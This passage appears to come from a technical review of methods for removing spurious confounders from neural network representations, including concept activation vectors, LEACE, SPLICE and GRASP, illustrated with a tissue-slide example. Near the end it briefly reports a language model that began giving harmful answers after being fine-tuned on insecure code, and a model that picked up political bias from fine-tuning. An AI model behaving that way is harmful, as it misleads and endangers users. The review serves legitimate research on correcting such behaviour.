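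But they never measured that angle. They could have done so for two of the datasets by rendering the same square on dark and bright backgrounds or by changing only a watermark's opacity. Dreyer and colleagues made this kind of measurement with artifacts they had inserted. In VGG-16, the pattern CAV's cosine similarity with the average shift was above 0.9, while the filters stayed below 0.6. However, they compared only types of CAV and did not test different numbers of examples.

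The asymmetric datasets indirectly test whether having only eight minority examples was the main limitation, because their class A has about 200 training images with the confounder and 200 without it. Under the assumptions of the 512-dimensional calculation, this would raise the cosine between the estimated and true directions from 0.44 to 0.87. Projection would then remove 76%, instead of 20%, of the confounder's shift along the true direction. If it was the main limitation, the corrections should have worked much better on these datasets.

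Both corrections raised accuracy less, on average, on the asymmetric versions than on the four symmetric ones. P-ClArC raised it by 7.6 points on the asymmetric versions and 15.2 on the symmetric ones, and RR-ClArC by 11.9 and 18.4. The asymmetric networks started from higher accuracies and had less room to improve, so the following table gives each gain as a share of the distance from the starting accuracy to 100%.

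| Dataset | P-ClArC, symmetric | P-ClArC, asymmetric | RR-ClArC, symmetric | RR-ClArC, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 56% | 54% | 58% | 76% |
| CelebA Smiling | 30% | 15% | 36% | 52% |
| CelebA Blond | 6% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| Camelyon17 | 38% | 25% | 58% | −1% |

The extra examples brought no visible benefit on any dataset for P-ClArC, the method for which Delzer and Bender offered the diagnosis. RR-ClArC corrected a larger share of the errors in three of the four asymmetric versions than in their symmetric counterparts, which fits the diagnosis. On the tissue slides, however, RR-ClArC achieved the best result of any method on the symmetric version, where each class has only eight examples of the rarer colour, but brought no improvement on the asymmetric version.

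This comparison has two weaknesses. The search could take its examples from either class, and Delzer and Bender do not report which it chose. If it chose class B in an asymmetric dataset, the direction still came from eight examples of the rarer kind. Fine-tuning also had fewer minority images in the asymmetric training sets, which contain 8 in total, than in the symmetric ones, which contain 16.

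Bender and colleagues varied the number of images directly for Squares and CelebA Smiling, keeping the correlation at 0.96. RR-ClArC improved with more images, but the uncorrected network did too. A larger dataset also provides more minority images for fine-tuning and validation. RR-ClArC's improvement could have come from any of these changes.

### Choosing a model on two validation images

Delzer and Bender call the variance in model selection the greatest challenge for P-ClArC. With two validation images in a group, one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average group accuracy by 12.5. The search for P-ClArC covered up to 156 combinations of settings (13 positions, 2 classes, 2 types of CAV and 3 kinds of pooling), not counting the number of epochs. A symmetric dataset has four minority images for validation. If all 156 models classified half of the minority images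 correctly, each would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. With independent errors, about ten models would have a perfect minority score by luck. Real errors are not independent, since all the models come from the same network, but luck can still affect which model is selected.

A formula from *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) puts a number on this uncertainty. The method in that paper repeats a procedure until its estimate of worst group accuracy falls clearly below the best value so far, by more than

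1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is an accuracy and n the number of images in the worst group. For p = 0.5 and n = 2, the margin is 69 percentage points. By that standard, a group of two images can hardly distinguish a good correction from a useless one.

Validation sets can be fairly small without causing such trouble. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports successful tuning on Waterbirds with only 119 validation images. In *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023), worst-group accuracy on the same dataset fell from 89.8% to 86.2% when the labelled validation set shrank to 5% of its size. In the comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), every method did worse when selection used ordinary accuracy, which needs no group labels.

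The clearest sign of a selection failure is in the results for symmetric CelebA Smiling with SpRAy labels. The 20 RR-ClArC models with the best validation scores differed widely on the test images. The top-ranked model reached 57.0%, while the twelfth did about as well as the best model with correct labels. So at least one direction estimated from the poor labels was good enough for a much better correction.

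On Follicles, validation selected a P-ClArC model that used a support vector machine's CAV and scored 76.6% on the test images. With a pattern CAV and all other settings unchanged, the model would have scored 81.1%. Delzer and Bender rightly present this as a failure of selection, but it also shows that the direction mattered, because only the type of CAV differed. The result provides little evidence about sets of eight, since even the smallest group had 93 training images. The gap is also uncertain. If the test groups have the same proportions as the full dataset, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, although testing both models on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

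The way settings were selected may also help explain why the simpler methods were steadier. Group DRO had only one setting to tune, so it had fewer chances to fit the two validation images by accident. RR-ClArC had the most settings, and small changes to them could alter its results drastically.

### The choice of layer

The position of the projection affected P-ClArC more than any other setting did. Dreyer and colleagues had always projected at the last convolutional layer and left the best choice open. Delzer and Bender expected simple confounders to need projection in early layers and complex ones in late layers. The results for squares fitted this expectation, because projecting directly after the first convolution worked best in both versions, on the validation and the test images.

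In the symmetric version of CelebA Blond, test accuracy was fairly stable across the middle layers, peaked at layer 4, and dropped at layer 1 and the two deepest positions. In the asymmetric version, test accuracy peaked at layer 6 and was lowest at the three deepest positions. Validation accuracy in the asymmetric version peaked at layer 1, so the search again picked a model that was not the best available. Layer 1 gave a small improvement in one version and noticeably harmed the other, although both contain the same kind of portraits and the same confounder.

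Projecting at an early layer also has an advantage unrelated to the quality of the direction. Fine-tuning changes only the layers after the projection, so nearly the whole network can relearn the task when the projection follows the first convolution, but only the final layer can adapt when it is at the last pooling layer. The differences between layers therefore reflect both the quality of the direction and how much of the network can retrain, and the study does not separate these effects.

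### What eight examples achieved on Squares

Squares is simple enough that one can plot a network's prediction for every combination of foreground and background brightness. With foreground brightness on the horizontal axis, the correct boundary between the classes is a vertical line at 0.5. In the symmetric version, the uncorrected network's boundary was almost horizontal, so its predictions depended almost entirely on the background.

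DFR left this boundary almost unchanged. Group DRO put about half of the minority images on the correct side, but it made the boundary irregular and misclassified some majority images. P-ClArC also corrected a considerable share of the minority images, without reducing accuracy or confidence in the majority groups. RR-ClArC corrected more of them and produced a smoother boundary, which came close to the ideal line in the asymmetric version.

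Delzer and Bender conclude that for Squares the few minority images were enough to compute a mostly accurate CAV. The preserved majority accuracy is weak support for this, because fine-tuning on 784 majority images would help preserve it with almost any direction. The improvement in the minority groups is better evidence. With the nearly perfect SpRAy labels, RR-ClArC reached 86.8% on the symmetric version, so computing the direction from only about eight images of the rarer kind did not prevent a large correction.

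This is plausible for this dataset because the background fills most of the image, so changing its brightness shifts many activations at once, while little else varies between images. The first convolution is also linear, so a brighter background shifts its output in almost the same direction in every image, except around the square, as the additive model requires. Even so, P-ClArC's worst group accuracy on the symmetric version was only 37.3%, and its boundary remained well short of the vertical line.

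Gender in a portrait has none of these advantages. Eight blond men may share a background colour by chance. More examples would average out such similarities, but a single direction might still not capture all the cues to gender. P-ClArC gained just 0.9 points on the asymmetric CelebA Blond, which had about 200 men and 200 women who were not blond for estimating the direction.

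## Methods for separating a confounder from correlated causal features

Separating a confounder from the causal features that accompany it requires further information, such as images that differ only in the confounder, class labels for the examples, or labels for other concepts. More examples of the same kind are not enough. Methods that don't use confounder labels rely instead on assumptions about how confounders appear in a network.

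### Controlled pairs

The two images in a controlled pair are meant to differ only in the confounder, so averaging the shift in activations over many pairs removes the term Δu. The method needs clean images and a realistic way to add the confounder, but no existing images that contain it.

Bareeva and colleagues measured how much using pairs improves a direction in ResNet18. The table shows the average cosine similarity between each CAV and the shifts in individual pairs.

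| CAV | Green box (FunnyBirds) | Reflections (ISIC2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern, from controlled pairs | 0.824 | 0.617 |
| Pattern, from dataset examples | 0.563 | 0.469 |
| Filter, from controlled pairs | 0.101 | 0.343 |
| Filter, from dataset examples | 0.042 | 0.328 |

Pairs improved the patterns considerably but hardly helped the filters, whose main problem is how they are calculated. The comparison somewhat favors the pairs, because the reference shifts come from the same kind of artificial insertion as the pairs.

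An inserted object can also hide a causal feature, as the green box did when it covered a bird's beak. If the box hides the beak in a share s of the pairs, and the beak contributes u to the activations, the average shift is v − su. If s = 0.3 and u and v are orthogonal and equal in length, the estimate tilts 17 degrees from v, away from the beak's direction. It is better to place the object where it covers no causal feature, or to discard the pairs in which it covers one.

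Some confounders are hard to insert. Recolouring a pink slide imitates a purple cast, but the two hospitals may also differ in how they cut the tissue or focus the scanner. Changing a portrait subject's gender takes a generative model, which may change other features too. Using pairs also doesn't remove any overlap between the confounder and causal features inside the network, so projection can still reduce accuracy on clean images. R-ClArC is meant to limit this loss.

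### Regression on the confounder and the class

A pattern CAV comes from a regression of the activations on the confounder label q alone. Adding the class label t as a second predictor means minimising

Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − qᵢh − tᵢk − b‖²

If the additive model holds and the class label captures the causal feature (c = t), h estimates v and k estimates u. To see why, first predict q from t and keep the remainder, q̃. In the running example, 2% of healthy slides and 98% of cancer slides are purple, so q̃ is −0.02 for A−, 0.98 for A+, −0.98 for B− and 0.02 for B+. These values average zero within each class, so q̃ is uncorrelated with t. The regression's estimate is then

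h = cov(z, q̃) / var(q̃) = [v cov(q, q̃) + u cov(t, q̃)] / var(q̃) = v

The last step uses cov(q, q̃) = var(q̃) and assumes that the remaining variation ε is unrelated to q̃.

This estimate is less precise than one from a regression on q alone. Its variance is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between confounder and class. For r = 0.96, this factor is 12.8. The 800 slides determine the colour direction only as precisely as 63 slides would if colour and diagnosis were unrelated, because nearly all the information comes from the 16 slides that break the usual pairing of colour and diagnosis.

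In the symmetric running example, the regression averages two differences between purple and pink slides, one among healthy slides and one among cancer slides. Its estimate has half the variance of the same-class rule's, which raises the cosine with the true direction from 0.44 to 0.57 in the 512-dimensional calculation. The pooled direction had a higher cosine, 0.69, but its error lay along the cancer direction, while the regression's error is in a random direction.

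The asymmetric version, with 200 healthy slides of each colour, is much easier. The factor there is only 1.4, and the regression automatically gives 93% of the weight to the healthy class, where the colours are well mixed.

Regression can also use measurements that are lost when confounders are reduced to yes/no labels. Delzer and Bender converted continuous confounders into two categories and considered one confounder at a time. A regression could instead use a follicle's measured size and include other confounders as further predictors, though each added predictor that correlates with the rest reduces precision further.

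The method fails when confounder and class always agree, since q̃ is then zero for every image. Like the same-class rule, it also leaves some cancer signal in h if purple and pink slides of the same class differ in severity. If the colour cast affects the two classes differently, the regression returns an average that may not fit either class.

### Making the directions orthogonal

Orthogonalisation uses labels for several concepts and adjusts their directions together. Erogullari and colleagues proposed it to separate overlapping directions such as "beard" and "necktie". They place the CAVs, scaled to length 1, in the rows of a matrix C and minimise

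L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The first term is the usual regression loss for pattern CAVs. The second sums the squared cosine similarities between different CAVs, and α sets its strength. A further weight, β, can strengthen or weaken the penalty for chosen pairs of concepts.

They applied this to the 40 labelled attributes of CelebA and to computer-generated birds whose beaks and tails matched in 70% of cases. In VGG16 and ResNet18, the directions became almost perfectly orthogonal within 300 epochs. The average AUC for detecting the concepts often rose at first and then settled slightly below its starting value. In VGG16, AUC rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". Values of α between 10⁻⁴ and 1 gave high orthogonality and a high AUC, while much larger values produced orthogonal directions that no longer detected the concepts well.

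Erogullari and colleagues added the original and orthogonalised "necktie" directions to the internal code of an image generator to see what each direction contained. The original direction also gave people moustaches and glasses. The orthogonalised one added a necktie with fewer other changes.

To test removal, they put a timestamp on 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others, and a white box on 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. P-ClArC with the ordinary timestamp direction slightly improved VGG16's accuracy on timestamped images but clearly reduced it on clean ones. With the orthogonalised direction, accuracy was high on both. This is direct evidence that the method can reduce the unintended damage from removal, though it comes from one network and one artificial confounder.

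Orthogonalisation works best when the estimated vectors overlap but the true directions do not. With pooled examples, the estimates in the running example are (0.96, 1) for colour and (1, 0.96) for cancer, where the first coordinate represents cancer and the second colour. If the penalty turns both vectors by the same angle until they are orthogonal, it recovers the true directions, (0, 1) and (1, 0). If cancer shifts the activations twice as far as colour does, the same procedure reduces the error in the colour vector from 62 degrees to 18.

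When the two directions overlap in the network itself, the same adjustment makes correct directions wrong. Suppose the true directions are (0.6, 0.8) for colour and (1, 0) for cancer. Turning each about 18 degrees away from the other makes them orthogonal and changes the colour direction to (0.32, 0.95). Projecting out this new colour direction keeps 95% of the cancer signal instead of 80%, but it also leaves 32% of the colour cast, which later layers process as evidence of cancer.

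Cosine similarities between CAVs can't distinguish these two situations. In CelebA, "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" had very similar directions. Smiling raises the cheeks and often opens the mouth, so it makes sense for a network to represent these features together. A smaller β would relax the penalty for such a group, but choosing β requires knowing which overlaps are genuine. The method also can't separate a confounder from a causal feature that nobody has labelled.

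### Repeated projection

*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) is a method from natural language processing. It trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, projects out the classifier's weight vector, and repeats both steps until no linear classifier can detect the concept. It needs concept labels but does not account for the class.

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved that this procedure can fail because widest-margin classifiers tend to use correlated task features. This can happen even when concept and task occupy separate coordinates and the concept's coordinates identify it perfectly. The classifier will still use the task's coordinates if they help with the examples closest to its boundary. The first projection then mixes concept and task, and further projections can't undo the mixing.

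In the toy latent space, projection along the faulty colour direction left the purple slide with a cancer coordinate of 0.96 and the pink slide with 1.92. A classifier that uses only this coordinate ignored colour before the projection but would depend on colour after it. A second projection in a different direction would leave nothing in this two-dimensional space.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP in the same way, on text classifiers trained not to use the concept, which a good removal method should have left unchanged. In an artificial task of detecting number words, with sentence length as the confounder, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%), and it fell faster when the task and confounder labels were more strongly correlated. The same happened when the task was recognising contradictions in MultiNLI, with negation words as the confounder, except when the labels were uncorrelated.

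Stopping the projections early did not solve the problem. When the task and concept labels agreed in 80% of the sentences, accuracy on the artificial task began to drop after about seven projections. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, much more than before the correction.

Kumar and colleagues recommend this use of a clean classifier as a general check. They also propose a *spuriousness score*:

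|1 − (minority accuracy of the classifier) / (minority accuracy of a clean classifier)|

If a corrected network classifies 60% of the minority groups correctly and a clean network 80%, the score is 0.25. The clean network is trained only on examples with one value of the concept. In the running example, it would be trained only on pink slides, of which just 8 show cancer.

*Adversarial removal* trains the network to perform its task while preventing a second classifier from detecting the concept. In their experiments on MultiNLI, the second classifier's accuracy fell only to about the rate at which the task and concept labels agreed. Even perfect removal would not lower it further, because features of the task still help to predict a correlated concept. In the running example, anyone who knows the diagnosis can guess the colour of a slide with 98% accuracy, so a method that makes the colour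 unpredictable must also alter the evidence of cancer.

### LEACE and SPLICE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, provides exactly that kind of guarantee. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, call it *linear guardedness*: no linear classifier can use the corrected activations to predict the concept. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the concept label, so the matrix P that transforms the centred activations has to satisfy

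P cov(z, q) = 0

Of all the matrices that do, LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least on average. For a yes/no confounder, its formula simplifies to

z′ = z − [w · (z − z̄) / (w · h)] h, with h = cov(z, q) and w = Σ_z⁻¹h

Here z̄ is the mean activation and Σ_z is the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector h points in the direction of the pattern CAV, and w is the filter from an unpenalised linear regression. LEACE uses the filter to measure how much of the confounder an image contains, then subtracts that amount of the pattern.

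Holstege and colleagues extended LEACE to protect the main task. Their method, SPLICE, adds a second condition:

P cov(z, t) = cov(z, t)

SPLICE provably satisfies both conditions with the smallest possible average change to the activations. The proof assumes that, after rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction, the activations' covariances with the confounder and with the class have no direction in common. Perfectly correlated yes/no labels violate this assumption because the two covariances then coincide.

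A second theorem shows that any two projections that remove the same direction lead to identical predictions if a linear classifier is retrained afterwards without regularisation, because they leave the same information. The predictions after LEACE, SPLICE and ordinary projection along the pattern CAV can therefore differ only if the classifier stays fixed or is retrained with regularisation.

Holstege and colleagues tested both situations. In the first, they retrained regularised classifiers to recognise professors from biographies while removing gender, and to recognise toxic comments while removing the language. When the removed concept was strongly correlated with the label in the training data, SPLICE had higher average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE and ordinary projection on test sets without that correlation.

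In the second, they left the model's final layer unchanged. The test used sentences about professions to measure how strongly gender stereotype (as for "plumber") and factual gender (as for "waitress") affected a language model's preference for "he" over "she". In each cell, the first number is the factor by which one unit of stereotype multiplies the odds of "he", and the second is the factor for factual gender. A value of 1 means no effect.

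| Model | Uncorrected | Ordinary projection | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 / 15.71 | 0.80 / 5.90 | 0.85 / 12.14 | 0.79 / 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 / 20.20 | 0.84 / 4.81 | 0.88 / 16.32 | 0.81 / 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 / 19.02 | 0.87 / 3.50 | 0.88 / 7.68 | 0.82 / 13.43 |

All three methods almost eliminated the effect of the stereotype, and SPLICE kept the most factual information. But preserving the covariance did not keep the models' behaviour constant. The factual effect grew by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and fell by 29% in Llama 3. When Holstege and colleagues applied SPLICE to the pixels of portraits to remove smiling and preserve glasses, it also tended to exaggerate the difference between people with and without glasses, by darkening the area around the eyes of those with glasses and lightening it for those without. They also report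 that SPLICE sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

### What pooled covariances preserve

The running example shows where the exaggeration comes from. Suppose cancer and colour shift the activations by orthogonal unit vectors u and v. In the pooled data, the covariance with the diagnosis is 0.25(u + 0.96v), so nearly half of what SPLICE protects is colour. All three methods remove the covariance with colour, which is 0.25(0.96u + v). As with any projection along the pooled direction, this leaves only the value of c − 0.96q in the plane of u and v, and that value barely differs between the two majority groups.

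The next table shows average scores from applying the methods to the earlier head, which scores slides as c + 2q and labels a slide "cancer" if its score is above 1.5. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Group | Correct answer | Before | Ordinary projection | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A− | Healthy | 0 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.76 |
| A+ | Healthy | 2 | 1.97 | 1.24 | −35.0 |
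| B− | Cancer | 1 | 1.03 | 1.76 | 38.0 |
| B+ | Cancer | 3 | 1.49 | 1.51 | 2.24 |

Unlike ordinary projection, LEACE and SPLICE put all four averages on the correct side of the threshold. SPLICE moves the averages of the majority groups much farther apart than LEACE does, but it magnifies the noise by the same factor, so with either method the head correctly classifies only 56% of the individual slides in those groups.

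SPLICE preserves the covariance with the diagnosis exactly. On the cancer coordinate, the average difference between the classes is 1 before and after the correction. After the correction, however, half of that difference comes from the 2% of slides that break the usual pairing, which SPLICE has moved far from the rest.

Giving all four groups equal weight in the covariances would solve this problem. The covariances would then be proportional to v and u, and SPLICE would remove v and keep u even if they overlap in the network, as projection with a suitable metric does. Using h and k from the joint regression would have the same effect. Either way, the estimate of the colour direction depends on the 16 exceptions, so its variance is again 12.8 times as large.

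The guarantee would then apply to balanced data. In the original data, a classifier could still guess the colour from the diagnosis, as it should be able to. *Joint subspace estimation*, an earlier method by Holstege and other colleagues, also gives up linear guardedness on the correlated data to keep more task information. It estimates orthogonal subspaces for the confounder and the task together, so it has the same risk as orthogonalised CAVs when the network's own directions overlap.

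### Removing a confounder without labels for it

Confounder labels can be hard to obtain, as Delzer and Bender found when they tried to derive them from heat maps. Several recent methods avoid labels by assuming that something else distinguishes the confounder.

The weakest assumption is that someone can name the confounder. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) obtains concept directions from CLIP, which represents images and text in a shared space. The method averages CLIP's vectors for several captions that mention the concept, and fits a linear map between CLIP's space and the latent space of the network being studied. This requires no images with concept labels, but it works only for concepts that CLIP represents well and the map carries over accurately. It might work for a purple colour cast,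 but probably not for a scanner's characteristic noise.

To explain predictions, they propose an erasure method that sets an image's coordinate along the unwanted concept to zero and keeps its coordinates along all other named concepts. This doesn't solve the problem of overlap, because the coordinates it keeps can include a contribution from the unwanted concept. In the earlier example with colour at (0.6, 0.8) and cancer at (1, 0), the purple slide at (4.2, 1.6) has a coordinate of 4.2 along the cancer direction, of which 1.2 comes from the colour cast. The method moves the purple slide to (4.2, −3.15) and the pink one to (3, −2.25), so they still differ.

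*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the confounder in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a language model's weights. Its method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest component of the change in each weight matrix. It then fine-tunes the original model again, removing that component from every gradient. The model keeps whatever it had learned along this direction before fine-tuning but can't easily come to rely on it more.

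GRASP depends on three assumptions:

- The confounder pushes the weights in the same direction in every example.
- The task is complex, so its effect is spread over many directions.
- The confounder's effect on the weights is much larger than the task's, because the pretrained model did not expect the two to occur together.

Apart from sampling noise, the agreement between the component GRASP finds and the confounder's true component is at least 1 − 2m/(a√r), where a is the average size of the confounder's effect, m is the size of the task's effect, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If a is ten times m and r is 16, the agreement is at least 0.95. If a equals m and r is 1, the bound is −1, which guarantees nothing.

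In one test, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. GRASP reduced the share of harmful answers to those questions from 59.1% to zero, while the model's score on the coding task fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. In another test, they fine-tuned a smaller model on financial advice from mostly right-leaning authors. Fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer to other political questions from 0.336 to 0.473, and GRASP lowered it to 0.397.

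The tissue slides would probably violate the second and third assumptions. When a linear head starts from zero weights, the first training step moves the weights along the covariance between its inputs and the diagnosis, which is proportional to u + 0.96v. About half of the strongest component of the change would therefore represent cancer, and blocking that component would make it harder for the network to learn the task.

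Another approach assumes that confounders account for most of the variation in the activations. In *Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 32 of 1,024 dimensions explained over 75% of the variance in CLIP's activations for real and manipulated faces. They attribute this variation mainly to identity and background, which don't indicate whether a face is forged. Their method uses only the labels "real" and "fake" to learn a small subspace to remove from several layers. But the training objective doesn't identify the removed subspace as spurious. In the running example, colour helps to predict 98% of the labels, so training would be unlikely to remove it.

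*Let Samples Speak* (2025) instead rescales each channel of the activations separately to move images towards an estimate of their class's unbiased average. Ideally, a channel that contains only the confounder gets a weight of 0, and one that contains only a causal feature keeps a weight of 1. This requires a good estimate of the unbiased average and features that occupy separate channels. For example, if the first channel encodes cancer and the colour cast has the direction (0.6, 0.8), removing the second channel leaves the part of the colour cast that lies in the first.

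Separating a confounder from a correlated causal feature requires an assumption or an extra source of data. Suppose the visible tissue changes matched the recorded diagnosis in only 98% of slides, as colour does. The two features would then predict the label equally well, and a researcher could not tell from that dataset alone that colour was the confounder. A second dataset with a different relationship between colour and cancer could make this possible.

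Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed this use of several data sources, or "environments", in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* Their number γ measures how differently the sources pair the confounders with the label. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are causal. In one version of their model, the number of examples needed from each source is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples that number. Data from a few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than data from many similar ones.

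The sources must also differ along every confounding direction. The differences between the averages of E sources span at most E − 1 directions, so in this model data from two hospitals can reveal at most one. Even with enough data, finding the causal direction may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues constructed cases in which an exhaustive search finds it from a moderate number of examples but no fast algorithm can, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume.
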